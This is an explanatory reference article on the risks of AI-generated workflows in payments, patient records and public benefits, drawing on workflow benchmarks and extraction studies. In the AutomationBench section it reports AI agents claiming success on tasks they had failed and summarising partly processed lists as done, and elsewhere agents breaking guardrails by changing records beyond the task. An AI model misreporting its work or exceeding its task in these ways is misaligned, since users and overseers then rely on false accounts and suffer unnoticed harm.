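# Risks of AI-generated workflows in payments, patient records and public benefits

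## What is an AI-generated workflow?

A workflow is a saved sequence of steps that software runs automatically each time a set event occurs. Offices have long used workflows for small repetitive jobs, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet and emailing the sales team when a customer fills in a form. People used to build each one by hand, by writing code or connecting boxes on a screen. Now a person can describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI model builds the workflow. An AI-generated workflow is one in which an AI model wrote all or most of the steps, rules or code from such a description.

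The examples vendors publish are low-stakes. Microsoft, whose Power Automate product turns typed descriptions into workflows, suggests posting a message to a team channel when an email arrives. The same method can produce a workflow that sends bank transfers, searches patient records or ends a family's food assistance, and the person typing the description may go through much the same few screens.

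### The parts of a workflow

Every workflow begins with a trigger, such as an arriving email, a submitted form, a set time of day or a person pressing a button. Each step after that takes data from the step before, does one thing with it (looks up a row, reformats a date, sends a message) and passes the result on. Conditions determine which steps run next. For example, a workflow might ask a manager about any invoice over $5,000 and pay the others without asking. Connectors are ready-made links that let a workflow read from or write to another system, such as a mailbox, a bank or a records database. If no connector exists, a platform may offer a general request step that can contact almost any web service.

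Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, counted the parts of 10,803 templates that users of n8n, an open workflow platform, had shared publicly by July 2026. The median template had 17 boxes on its diagram, and its longest path had 8 steps. Some of the boxes are probably annotations, since Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, found that about a quarter of the boxes in a similar n8n collection were sticky notes and other items that execute nothing. In Wu and colleagues' set, 45% of templates contained an "If" condition, half contained the general request step, and 24% contained at least one loop, which repeats any mistakes inside it. People choose which templates to publish, so these figures are only a rough guide to what companies run in private.

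In workflows that handle money or records, the most important part is the credential, which barely shows on the diagram. A credential is a stored proof of identity, such as a password, key or access token, that a workflow uses to sign in to another system. The workflow can reach anything the credential can reach. According to n8n's *Create and edit credentials*, the default is a fixed credential, so the platform signs in with the same one no matter who starts the workflow. A receptionist who isn't allowed to open lab results could then start a workflow that opens them with a doctor's login. On enterprise plans, n8n can instead use the credential of the person who starts the run. Owners can also share a credential so that colleagues can run or publish workflows with it.

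Security engineers have a rule called least privilege, which is to give software only the access its task needs. A workflow that lists overdue blood tests needs to read names and test dates, but it doesn't need to read psychiatric notes or change anything. n8n partly supports the rule by letting users list the web domains to which the general request step may send a credential. But someone has to work out what access the task needs, and the most readily available credential is likely to be the builder's own, which carries all the access the builder has for their job.

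### From a sentence to production

Suppose someone types, "When an invoice arrives by email, record it in the ledger and pay the supplier." The model first has to turn the words into steps. *Classifier-Augmented Generation for Structured Workflow Prediction* (Gschwind, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for IBM's DataStage, a tool for moving data between business systems. DataStage offers 142 kinds of step. The system cuts the description into fragments, matches each fragment to candidate steps with a small classifier, and has a language model choose the final list from the candidates. Steps can be lost in the process. In one trial, the description called for splitting full names into two columns and then capitalizing them, but most models returned only the splitting step.

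The model then fills in each step's settings with what it can find in the description. A DataStage step has about 28 settings on average, and one has 111. IBM's system discards any setting whose name or value does not fit the step, or that fails certain outside checks, such as whether a named database connection exists. This keeps the workflow valid, but it can also drop something the person asked for. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on writing workflows with a simpler design. The models supplied only the essential settings, and the rest took default values. Under either design, the finished workflow can contain settings that nobody chose on purpose.

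The system also links the steps together and writes everything into a structured file in JSON or YAML, plain-text formats that both people and programs can read. n8n publishes a three-step example in which a form asks the visitor for an access key, a second step fetches NASA's picture of the day, and a third sends the visitor to the image. The file lists the steps with their settings, and a separate block records which step feeds which. The credential appears only as a name and an ID code, so someone who copies the file does not get the key. In Zhong and colleagues' set-up, the model writes JSON, and a converter turns it into the YAML that a platform called Dify imports. All 15 models scored lower on doing the task than on producing a file that passed the checks, so a successful import is weak evidence that the workflow will do its task.

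The diagram on the screen is drawn from this file but omits some of its details. Tang and colleagues, for example, describe a workflow that sorts incoming email and drafts replies. The file specifies that it checks the mailbox every 15 minutes, but the diagram doesn't show this. Because the file only records the design, it doesn't show how the workflow behaves on real inputs. Someone who approves a generated workflow by looking over its diagram has therefore checked less than they may think.

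The user then reviews the workflow. In Power Automate, Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistant) shows the trigger and actions it proposes, and the user accepts them or types a correction. The user then checks the connected accounts, some of which Copilot may already have set up. A green mark means a connection is configured correctly, and a red one means it needs attention. If the user has two bank accounts, however, a green mark does not show whether the workflow is connected to the right one. n8n (2026) warns of a similar error in its guidance for AI coding tools. If the tool does not specify a credential, the platform attaches the most recently edited one of the right type, and silently picks the wrong one when the user has several.

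n8n's *Use AI Workflow Builder* lists what the company sends to the model while this goes on. The list includes the user's messages, the current design and any mock data. Credential details stay behind, which is sensible, and so do records of the workflow's past runs. If a live workflow has been going wrong for a month, the model that revises it works without that history unless the user types it in.

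Testing is up to the user. Microsoft recommends a test after the user has saved the workflow, but does not describe it as required. In n8n, a person tests by pressing a button, and can freeze the output of any step so that later test runs reuse it instead of calling the outside service. Live runs ignore frozen data, according to n8n's *Types of executions*. Freezing is convenient while building, but if the builder froze the bank's reply at the start, no later test run tested the bank step.

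Then somebody switches the workflow on, and it enters production, meaning live use on real people, money and records. In n8n, the user does this with a Publish button. After that, schedules and events in connected apps start the workflow with no one present, according to n8n's *Save and publish workflows*. Live runs do not appear on the editing screen as tests do, and a person has to open a separate list to see them. Before version 2.0, n8n made changes to an active workflow live as soon as the user saved them. It now also offers an optional review, which blocks publishing while it is open.

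How much testing a workflow gets before it goes live also depends on the systems it connects to. *How do you review n8n Enterprise workflows without a full staging environment?*, a post on n8n's forum, describes an organization where about 90 people were actively building workflows, some of which had come to interact with critical live systems. The organization wanted each change reviewed before it went live. It could not build a realistic test copy because many of the outside services it used offered no test accounts. This is one organization's account of itself, but the obstacle is general. If a payment service has no test account, a payment step cannot be fully tested without making a real payment.

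### Three roles for AI

People use "AI workflow" for at least three arrangements, and they go wrong in different ways.

In the first, AI writes the workflow but does not help run it. Gschwind and colleagues stress that a workflow from their system can run repeatedly without a language model. Any error in the workflow remains until someone corrects it. If the model wrote "greater than" where the policy is "greater than or equal to", every case exactly at the threshold will be decided wrongly. However, the rule is in a file where a reviewer could find it.

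In the second, the running workflow contains a model step, which sends data to an AI model and uses its answer. Such a step might read the total off a scanned invoice or sort messages by urgency. Wu and colleagues found AI-supported steps in 51% of the n8n templates, but this figure is approximate because they used an AI model to label the steps. The model is used on every run, and its answer can be wrong for one invoice and right for the next.

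The third arrangement is an agent, which receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps as it goes, so nobody can inspect the complete sequence beforehand. n8n offers agents as a feature separate from workflows, labels them a preview, and advises against relying on them in production workflows. In practice, agents and workflows overlap. About a third of the templates that Wu and colleagues counted have an "AI Agent" step inside an otherwise fixed sequence. Their prototype turns the record of an agent's finished task into a workflow that a person can edit and run again.

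A coding agent that builds a workflow fits the first role, because what matters for an invoice or a benefits claim is what runs when it is processed. The tool acts as an agent while it builds, but the result is an ordinary saved sequence of steps. This reference mainly covers the first role, and covers the second where a generated workflow contains a model step.

### Who builds them, and with what

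Office staff who do not program usually generate workflows on platforms such as Power Automate and n8n. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, and Google Cloud also offer tools that generate workflows from plain descriptions. Specialists use these features as well. Gschwind and colleagues report that the DataStage system serves both novices and experts, and that the experts mostly want it to fill in settings that they then review lightly. A light review is useful when an expert does it, but a novice looking at the same 28 settings has little to compare them with.

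Programmers more often use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code on request. These agents can produce a standalone script that runs every night, which is also a workflow even though it has no diagram. They can also create, edit, test and run workflows inside the n8n platform, which they connect to through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software). Coding agents lack information about n8n's conventions by default, so n8n publishes written guidance to go with the connection, covering matters such as error handling and credentials.

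App builders are a third kind of tool. They generate a whole web application from a description, and at least one, Lovable, can connect to n8n in the same way.

The permissions on these connections apply least privilege to the builder, so a user can let an AI tool read workflows without letting it create or run them. The control is coarse because n8n's administrators cannot reserve a particular workflow for a particular tool. When a connected tool executes a workflow, n8n runs the published version in production mode unless the tool requests a manual run.

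Contractors may use any of these tools. A small firm or public agency that hires a contractor to set up an automation can end up running a workflow that nobody on its staff has read.

### Why payments, records and benefits need more care

Someone can delete a message that a workflow posts to a team channel by mistake, but errors in payments, patient records and public benefits are harder to undo. Once a bank transfer has settled, the sender generally depends on the recipient's goodwill or the banks' help to get the money back, and a fraudster will probably have moved it already. A disclosure of patient records cannot be undone. A clinic that sends a list of patients to the wrong person can ask them to delete it, but they may still remember who was on it. With benefits, the harm comes partly from the delay. A household that wrongly loses food assistance may get it back weeks later with arrears,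 but it still needed food in the meantime. A patient who loses health coverage may miss treatment that would have worked better earlier.

Automation increases the number of cases an error can affect. A clerk who misreads a rule gets cases wrong one at a time, and a colleague or an angry caller may point out the mistake along the way. A workflow can apply the same misreading to everyone in a nightly batch before the office opens.

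Three examples recur in the sections that follow, one for each sector:

- A bookkeeper asks for a workflow that picks up supplier invoices from a mailbox, reads the amount and the bank details, and pays them through the company's bank connector. It needs the power to send money, and it must not pay the same invoice twice.
- A clinic manager asks for a workflow that searches the records database each morning for patients overdue for a routine test and sends the list to the nurses. The job calls for a few facts about some patients, while the credential at hand may open every record in the clinic.
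- A benefits office asks for a workflow that takes in a household's food-assistance renewal, compares its size and income with the program's limits, and renews or ends the support. If the comparison is wrong, the household can lose its grocery money even though every step ran without an error.

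## How often are generated workflows wrong, and who notices?

When a generated workflow stops with an error, somebody usually finds out. But a workflow can also run to the end and do the wrong thing. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning that the workflow reports success or carries on after an error. Researchers estimate how often models make such mistakes mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Published workflows, such as the 6,003 from n8n that Tang and colleagues analysed, help less because they record only the design.

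### Valid files, wrong results

The Chat2Workflow benchmark, on which Zhong and colleagues tested 15 models, comes closest to the situation of an office worker who describes a workflow and then leaves it running. Three computer science undergraduates built its 27 tasks from real workflow files they collected from official sources and GitHub. Each task has two to four rounds, and each round gives an instruction to add, change or remove something. Each of the 79 instructions has three test cases that cover the workflow's different branches, 237 in total.

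Each model receives two scores. The pass rate is the share of instructions for which it produced a structurally sound workflow. A workflow is structurally sound if its file is readable, the platform can import it, its inputs and outputs match the requested ones, and its steps agree with the plan the model wrote alongside it. The resolve rate is the share of test cases in which the workflow ran and its output met the request.

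Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate, 80.17%, and the highest resolve rate, 60.20%. If a workflow that failed the structural checks also counted as failing its test cases, as the two-stage design implies, then workflows that passed every structural check still failed about one test in four. The gap was wider for other models, such as GLM-4.6, an open model with a pass rate of 62.45% and a resolve rate of 35.02%. The benchmark's enterprise tasks, which automate business processes using a company's internal documents, are the closest to handling invoices and benefit renewals. On those tasks, Gemini had a pass rate of 86.11% and a resolve rate of 64.82%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 61.11% and 27.78%.

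The resolve rate is lenient about files. The benchmark checks only that a file is of the right type, so a workflow whose only output was a PDF with the wrong amounts would pass. For text, an AI model (GPT-5.1) judged whether the output met the request. Three volunteers reviewed a sample of 463 of those judgments, and all three endorsed about 93% of them.

The instructions were also clearer than most office requests, which can be as vague as "pay the supplier". The volunteers kept only instructions from which a person could rebuild the workflow's main functions without ambiguity. The models received written guidance on all 20 kinds of step they could use.

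Zhong and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- Format errors break the rules of the file itself, for example with an unclosed bracket.
- Graph errors are faulty connections, such as a step that depends on a later one, an invented link, or a step connected to nothing.
- Semantic errors misuse a step. The model picks the wrong kind, sets it up incorrectly, or feeds it data it cannot use.
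- Consistency errors are mismatches between the workflow and the request, or between one part of the model's answer and another.

Who notices an error depends largely on the type of error. In one task, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct drew a forbidden link between a loop and the first step inside it, and the workflow could not run at all, which is annoying but safe. But if the bookkeeper's invoice workflow takes the subtotal instead of the total with tax, or pays on arrival instead of on the due date as requested, the file still imports, each step finishes, and the bank accepts the transfer. A supplier who is short of the tax will probably call, but one who gets the money a month early has little reason to.

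Most models also did worse as the conversation went on, with both scores falling over the first three rounds, though the decline slowed. GPT-5.2 improved slightly in the third round, but only because the two-round tasks were no longer counted. In this benchmark the model rewrites the complete workflow in every round, so it can damage a part that the user never mentioned. A bookkeeper who asks for one small change therefore has reason to test the whole workflow again.

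### Newer models, and the value of a test run

The strongest models tested in Chat2Workflow date from late 2025, and later ones are better at most things. Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 up to five attempts per workflow and automatically repaired the four most common errors, which raised its resolve rate by 6.05 percentage points. The gain may be small because all four repairs fixed errors of form, such as unreadable files and steps in the wrong order.

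*CHATDIFY* (Fan and Ma, 2026) reports much higher figures with 2026 models and a more thorough procedure. It set 100 tasks on the Dify platform. When the models wrote each workflow in a single attempt, Alibaba's Qwen-3.7 succeeded on 43%, DeepSeek-v4 on 15% and GLM-5.1 on 13%. These single-attempt scores are lower than the best Chat2Workflow scores, but the two studies used different tasks and gave the models different help.

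Fan and Ma then split the job among three agents. The first plans the steps, and the second fills in the settings and writes the file. The third checks the file, runs the workflow in a sandbox (an isolated test copy) on an input it makes up, and sends any faults back for repair, for up to three rounds. The success rate rose to 96% for Qwen-3.7, 91% for GLM-5.1 and 75% for DeepSeek-v4.

Most of the benefit of checking came from running the workflow. Without the test run and the judgement of its output, the three rates dropped to 73%, 71% and 44%. Without the checks on the file's structure, they dropped by only 3 to 8 points. This fits the gap in Chat2Workflow, since reading a file finds far fewer mistakes than trying it out. But with Qwen-3.7, the procedure processed about ten times as much text per task as a single attempt did.

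The 96% figure is probably too high. The system in effect revises each workflow until its AI judge approves, and the same judge decides whether the workflow succeeded. The judge also runs on the model that wrote the workflow, so if the writer misreads the request, the judge may well misread it in the same way. Each check uses only one test input. If a benefits workflow is tested only on a household below the income limit, the test doesn't show whether the workflow ends support correctly. Fan and Ma acknowledge that their figure may overestimate the true rate, but add that most workflows behaved as expected in their manual spot checks. None of their eight task categories is payments or case handling.

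### Agents that report success after failing

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) measures whether an AI agent can carry out an office task by itself. Shepard and Salimans both work for Zapier, which sells workflow automation. The agent gets one instruction and access to 47 simulated business apps, and it has to find the right records, follow any company policy and make the changes. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both ID numbers.

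This test scores agents on doing a task live, not on creating a saved workflow that will run again, so the scores are not error rates for generated workflows. They are still useful evidence of how well models handle business rules and scattered records, and of how far people can trust a model's account of its own work.

When the agent stops, a grading program compares the contents of the apps with what should be there. It does not consider the agent's closing message and gives no partial credit. It also checks for actions the agent should not have taken, such as emailing the whole company when the instruction named one person. A bookkeeper would similarly want to check that the right supplier was paid the right amount, and only once.

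In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 9.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 7.6%. These scores don't forecast performance on everyday office tasks, because Shepard and Salimans took any task that models found easy and made it harder with irrelevant records, near-identical names and policies that override one another. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Small models also scored roughly 80% to 100% on the hard tasks when given hints about where to look, which shows that those tasks were solvable.

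More worryingly, the models usually reported success on tasks they had failed. Opus did so in 72% of its failed tasks, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Opus failed about 90% of all tasks, so it falsely reported success on roughly 65% of the total. If it also reported success on every task it completed, only about one in eight of its success reports was true. That share depends heavily on how hard the tasks are, and on easy tasks nearly every success report would be true. But a user cannot tell from the report whether the task was easy or hard for the model.

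Some of the false reports came from tasks that involved lists. Given 12 emails or 8 sales leads to process, models often handled only some of them correctly and then wrote a summary as if they had handled them all. They also gave up on searches too early, or assumed that a record must be in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Similarly, if an agent pays 9 of 12 invoices but reports that it has paid them all, someone has to compare the ledger with the invoices in the mailbox to discover the error.

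False reports matter for saved workflows too, because coding agents now build and test them. If an agent falsely says it has tested the payment step, the user may publish a workflow that nobody has tried. Once the workflow is live, there may be no agent reporting on it, but the platform records a run as successful if no step returns an error, so the user can still think a run worked when it did not.

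Shepard and Salimans also found that models scored higher with fewer tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when they replaced the general web interfaces with Zapier's own actions, and to 14.3% when it had only the actions the task required. Zapier has an interest in the first comparison. The second suggests that least privilege improves accuracy as well as limiting damage.

Models also failed on different tasks. Gemini missed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved, although their overall scores were nearly the same. An organization that switches models could therefore get the same average score while tasks that used to work start to fail.

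### Scores since April

Agents improved quickly during 2026. On 4 December, the top finance score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* was 65%, from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best scores were 68% in both marketing and operations, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Less than eight months earlier, in April, the finance figure was 8.3%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*, an agency's summary of Zapier's page. April's 9.9% is not comparable with the 65% because it covers all six domains. Some of the rise in finance may come from changes to the test, which had reached version 1.0.6 by December, since Shepard and Salimans had said they would go on fixing bugs.

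Each domain figure is also the highest score any model reached at its best setting. Using the best model in each domain would complete about 58% of the tasks, so no single model can do better overall. LLM Reference's *AutomationBench*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 51.3% for Gemini 4 Argon on Zapier's private tasks in October. According to the page, most of its other entries come from the public tasks and are not directly comparable.

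Zapier first built AutomationBench to choose models for its own products, according to the company's *Introducing AutomationBench*. Zapier wrote the tasks, decided what counts as correct, and runs the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run the benchmark independently, but on tasks Zapier wrote. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 tasks from Zapier's private set and nearly 12,000 individual checks.

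Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must not be broken by the agent. Paying the invoice would be an objective, and leaving the other suppliers' bank details alone would be a guardrail. The headline score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any guardrail. Because it gives partial credit for a task, it is usually higher than Zapier's score.

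| Date (2026) | Source | What the score counts | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Shepard and Salimans | Whole tasks, all domains | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% |
| April | Mostly Serious | Whole tasks, finance only | Best model | 8.3% |
| July | Artificial Analysis | Objectives with no guardrail broken | Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for about 18% of tasks | 48.6% |
| October | LLM Reference | Whole tasks, all domains | Gemini 4 Argon | 51.3% |
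| November | Artificial Analysis | Objectives with no guardrail broken | Gemini 4 Neon | 79.3% |
| December | Zapier | Whole tasks, finance only | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |

In July every model broke guardrails. The rates Artificial Analysis reported ranged from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Finance was the hardest domain. Across all models, agents completed only about a third of its objectives, compared with roughly 60% in support and operations.

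By 29 November the leading models completed about 94% of objectives, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Gemini 4 Neon was one of them but scored only 79.3%, so it lost about 15 points for breaking guardrails. For money and records, this gap matters more than the 6% of objectives it missed. If an agent fails to pay an invoice, somebody can pay it later, but if it pays the invoice and also changes another supplier's bank details, nobody is looking for the error. Guardrail counts mean little alone, though, because some small models had no violations, most likely because they changed very little.

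In tests by other groups, agents also left a good deal of work for people to check. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee. Atomicwork (2026), which sells software for IT help desks, reported that the best model completed 50.56% of requests in a simulated help desk. Even when agents found the right fix, they often left related records or follow-up actions unfinished. Atomicwork has a product to sell, but this matches the half-finished lists in AutomationBench.

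### Flaws that a correct result can hide

All of these scores measure whether the work came out right, but a workflow can produce the right result and still be insecure. Suppose the clinic manager's workflow includes a form where a nurse types a patient's surname, and the generated code pastes that text straight into a database command. The form works for "Okafor", but someone who types a fragment of database code instead may be able to read every record in the clinic. Programmers call this an injection attack, and the usual defence is to pass the typed text separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as code to run.

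Chat2Workflow might not find a flaw like this, because its test cases check whether the output satisfies the request. A model could still write something unsafe, since the benchmark's 20 kinds of step include one that runs code and one that contacts web services. AutomationBench would miss other flaws. Its simulated apps require no login, so the scores cannot show whether a model would use a credential with far more access than the task needs. The guardrails cover some risks, such as a message to the wrong recipient. A high score on either benchmark therefore does not show that a workflow is safe to connect to patient records.

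Security flaws also tend to go unnoticed for longer than wrong results. An underpaid supplier has a reason to complain, but a database that strangers could read may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it.

### One wrong rule and many random slips

Error rates like these count every error equally, which hides an important difference between a model that makes occasional mistakes and a workflow that contains a wrong rule.

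Suppose a benefits office puts 10,000 households through a workflow each month, and 2% of the decisions are wrong at random. About 200 households of all kinds will get a wrong decision each month, and they will mostly be different households each time. Only about 4 of the 10,000 (2% of 2%) will get a wrong decision two months running. A household that asks the office to run its case again has a 98% chance of getting the right answer.

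Now suppose the decisions are perfectly consistent, but the program has a higher income limit for households with a disabled member, and the generated rule leaves it out. Of the 10,000 households, 1,500 have a disabled member, and 200 of those have incomes between the two limits. The workflow refuses all 200, so overall accuracy is 98%, as before. But now it refuses the same 200 households every month. A caseworker who reruns a case as a check will get the same wrong answer and become more confident in it.

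The error also affects only households with a disabled member, 13% of which get a wrong decision. The office will notice this only if it breaks its figures down by group, or if a tester happens to include a household with a disabled member and an income between the two limits. The tester will need more cases if such households are rare.

Random errors are harder to repair than a missing rule. Once somebody finds the missing rule, one edit corrects it, and the office can list every household it affected. To correct 200 random errors, staff would have to review all 10,000 decisions. Until somebody notices it, though, a missing rule does more harm than random errors, and the amount of damage depends mostly on how long that takes.

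Sometimes the people affected are in a poor position to notice an error. A refused household knows that its support has ended, but it can't tell that the decision was wrong unless it knows about the higher limit. In the clinic, a search that leaves out everyone who has changed doctors gives the nurses a plausible list each morning of patients who really are overdue. The nurses have no reason to question it, and the missing patients don't know the list exists.

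## What changes when a workflow asks an AI model to read or decide?

The missing income limit in the last example was an error in a fixed rule. This kind of rule compares a household's income with a limit and always gives the same answer for the same income. Someone can find the rule in the workflow's file, read it, and test it on one household just below the limit and another just above.

When a workflow step uses an AI model, the workflow file shows only the instruction, such as "find the monthly income on this pay slip", and not how the model will apply it. Builders accept this because employers lay out pay slips in too many ways for anyone to write a fixed rule that finds the income on all of them. The model's answer may vary from run to run, arrive in a form the next step cannot use, or be correctly formatted but wrong.

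### Same input, different answers

Language models pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove chance, identical requests can get different answers. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at that setting. The lab traced this mainly to batching, in which a provider's computers process many requests together. A change in the size of the batch can lead the model to pick a different word.

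Khatchadourian and Franco, who both work for IBM, ran five models on three finance tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, the two smallest models gave identical output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. The sample is small, and one of the two consistent models is IBM's own. The test counted any change in wording as a difference, even if the facts were the same. Database queries stayed stable when the temperature went up slightly, so a short answer such as an amount will probably be consistent in more than 12.5% of runs.

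Variation in a model's answers matters most when somebody challenges a decision months later, because an office that didn't keep the original answer may be unable to reproduce it. Answers can also change when nobody has changed the workflow. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a fault in its own software had caused random anomalies in Claude's output.

### From a scanned page to a database record

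Suppose a household sends the benefits office a scanned pay slip with its renewal. Text recognition turns the image into characters. A model then picks out the employer, pay date and monthly income. A format check confirms that the income is a number and the pay date is a date, and the last step writes both to the database. Some models read the image directly, combining the first two steps.

An error can enter at either of the first two steps, and the format check stops only some of them.

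| What goes wrong | Example on the pay slip | What a format check does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is empty or breaks off | No usable fields | Stops it |
| A value has the wrong type | "About 1,900" as the income | Stops it |
| A required field is missing | No pay date | Stops it |
| Text recognition misreads a digit | $1,300 becomes $1,800 | Passes it |
| The model picks the wrong figure | The total for the year so far as the monthly income | Passes it, unless the check also sets an upper limit |
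| The model makes up a value | A pay date for a slip that shows none | Passes it |

*From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of forms and receipts, concludes that stronger language models cannot recover information lost in an earlier step, and that average recognition scores can hide errors in the values that matter. For example, a recognizer can read 99% of the characters on a form correctly and still fail because it misread the first digit of the income.

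When a form is long, AI models often make errors that a format check catches. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, and 103 of the 210 attempts produced no valid output. In 41 of those the model returned nothing, and in 31 a stray comma made the file unreadable. No model produced a valid file for company reports with 369 fields. The valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents, and about 73% of their fields were right. AI companies offer a mode that forces the output into a given format, but using it lowered the share of valid files from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some of the more complicated formats.

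With simpler forms, nearly all the output follows the required format, and the remaining errors are wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including one made by the researchers' own company. GPT-5.4 followed the format in 99.97% of 5,000 text records but got every field right in only 48.6%. The best model on text got 83.0% of individual values right, and the best on text recognized from PDFs got 67.2%. The marking was strict enough to count "United States" in place of "American" as wrong, so the rate of errors that matter is lower. But some errors were real, such as a model returning an age range of 25 to 35 when the source gave 15 to 35. A format check would accept either range.

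*VAREX* (2026) found that very small models fail mostly on format, while somewhat larger ones misread or invent values. A format check is therefore less useful with a better model, because it doesn't catch the errors that remain.

An AI model can return output in the right format with the wrong contents. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five commercial systems, built on 2025 models, read the payee, amount, date and bank on 750 computer-generated cheques. The systems never returned malformed output, but they got all four fields right on only 14.8% to 45.4% of the cheques. Dates caused the most trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, a total of 990 for 750 cheques. A check that allowed only one date per cheque would have stopped some of them.

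Small open models did much better after training on about 3,000 similar cheques, and the best got all four fields right on 88.9% of cheques. But when Patel and colleagues tested one of these trained models on 400 Indian-style cheques, it gave the date 06/05/2024 for every one. Each answer was a valid date, so the mistake was obvious only across all 400.

Other checks catch more errors. Confirming that an invoice's line items add up to its total exposes many misread amounts, though not a misread date. An office could also compare independent readings of a document and send any disagreements to a person. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) combined two recognition models with two ways of extracting fields. Where all four combinations agreed, the value was right 98.7% of the time, compared with a little over 87% across all fields.

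If a workflow requires a pay date, a model may invent one when the document has none. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, a benchmark of 10,656 real receipts, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tell models to leave missing fields blank. In training, they penalize models for filling in a value that the receipt doesn't contain.

Once the last step writes the income to the database, it looks like any other number. If the model misread it, the household can lose its support even if the fixed rule that compares income with the limit is correct.

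### When the model decides

A reviewer can check a misread income against the pay slip, but there may be no document to check a model's judgement against.

In June 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, reported on a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, had used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the code and had an AI model mark contracts that could be cut. He told it to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including one for internet service, an error ProPublica blamed on unclear and conflicting instructions.

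The tool also misread the contracts' values, listing more than a thousand of them at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those figures would all pass a format check, but a simple count would have shown that a thousand contracts had the same value. The model was outdated and cheap, and a newer one might have read the amounts correctly, but it would still have had to guess what counted as supporting patient care.

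The department said it reviews contracts internally before deciding on them, according to the AI Incident Database's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The same summary reports that cancellations influenced by the tool had already affected research and care programs. These reports don't suggest that an AI model wrote the script, so the case is evidence about using a model as a step in a workflow, not about AI-generated code.

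### How builders handle model output

Tang and colleagues studied how much protection people put around model steps in n8n workflows. They collected 6,003 workflows that use a language model from n8n's public template library, excluding duplicates and templates with no working logic, and mapped the steps and links in each one. The model's main task was writing text in about 31% of the workflows and extracting information in 18%.

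Only 1,829 workflows, about 30%, had any of n8n's built-in ways of handling errors, such as retrying a failed step. To find out which of these error handlers protected against bad model output, the researchers traced the links backwards from each one. They counted a handler only if they reached a model step before an outside tool or another handler. This left 684 workflows, or 11%.

Most of the error handling keeps the workflow running. The study found 2,608 settings that control what a step does after an error, 1,854 that retry it, and 1,575 that make a step pass something on even when it has no normal output. Only 111 steps stop the run with an error. If a builder has set the next step to continue after an error, even a malformed answer, which should be easy to catch, can become a silent failure. A false value in the right format triggers none of these settings, because the platform detects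 no error.

Tang and colleagues also traced up to six steps forward from each model to see whether its output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database. The output could reach one directly in 26.52% of workflows, through workflow logic in 41.80%, and through a human approval in 2.78% (167 workflows). Another 22.71% had no path to an outside action, and the researchers could not trace the remaining 6.20%.

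The 41.80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because "logic" includes any condition or parser on the path, even a bare format check. The approval figure could be too high, because a workflow counts as human-approved even if only one of its paths has an approval. It could also be too low, because the search required explicit signs such as the phrase "wait for approval" and may have missed approvals that the builder described differently.

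These are also public templates, many of them probably tutorials or demonstrations, and the outside action is often just a chat message. A company may add approvals before using a template on real invoices. The files contain only the design, so they can't show whether an error path ever ran.

### An invoice workflow and its checks

One template in the study resembles the bookkeeper's example, though it tracks invoices and does not pay them. Han's *Automated Invoice Payment Tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB* starts when someone uploads an invoice or receipt to the chat app Slack. A text-recognition service reads the file, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, extracts the vendor, invoice number, currency and totals.

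The checks that follow are better than most. A code step cleans up the model's answer and converts the amounts to a standard form. The workflow then looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with those already in a Notion database. A fixed rule determines the next action, such as recording a new unpaid invoice or marking an old one as paid. If the currencies don't match, the payment exceeds the amount due or the case is ambiguous, the workflow sends a question to a person in Slack and waits for an answer.

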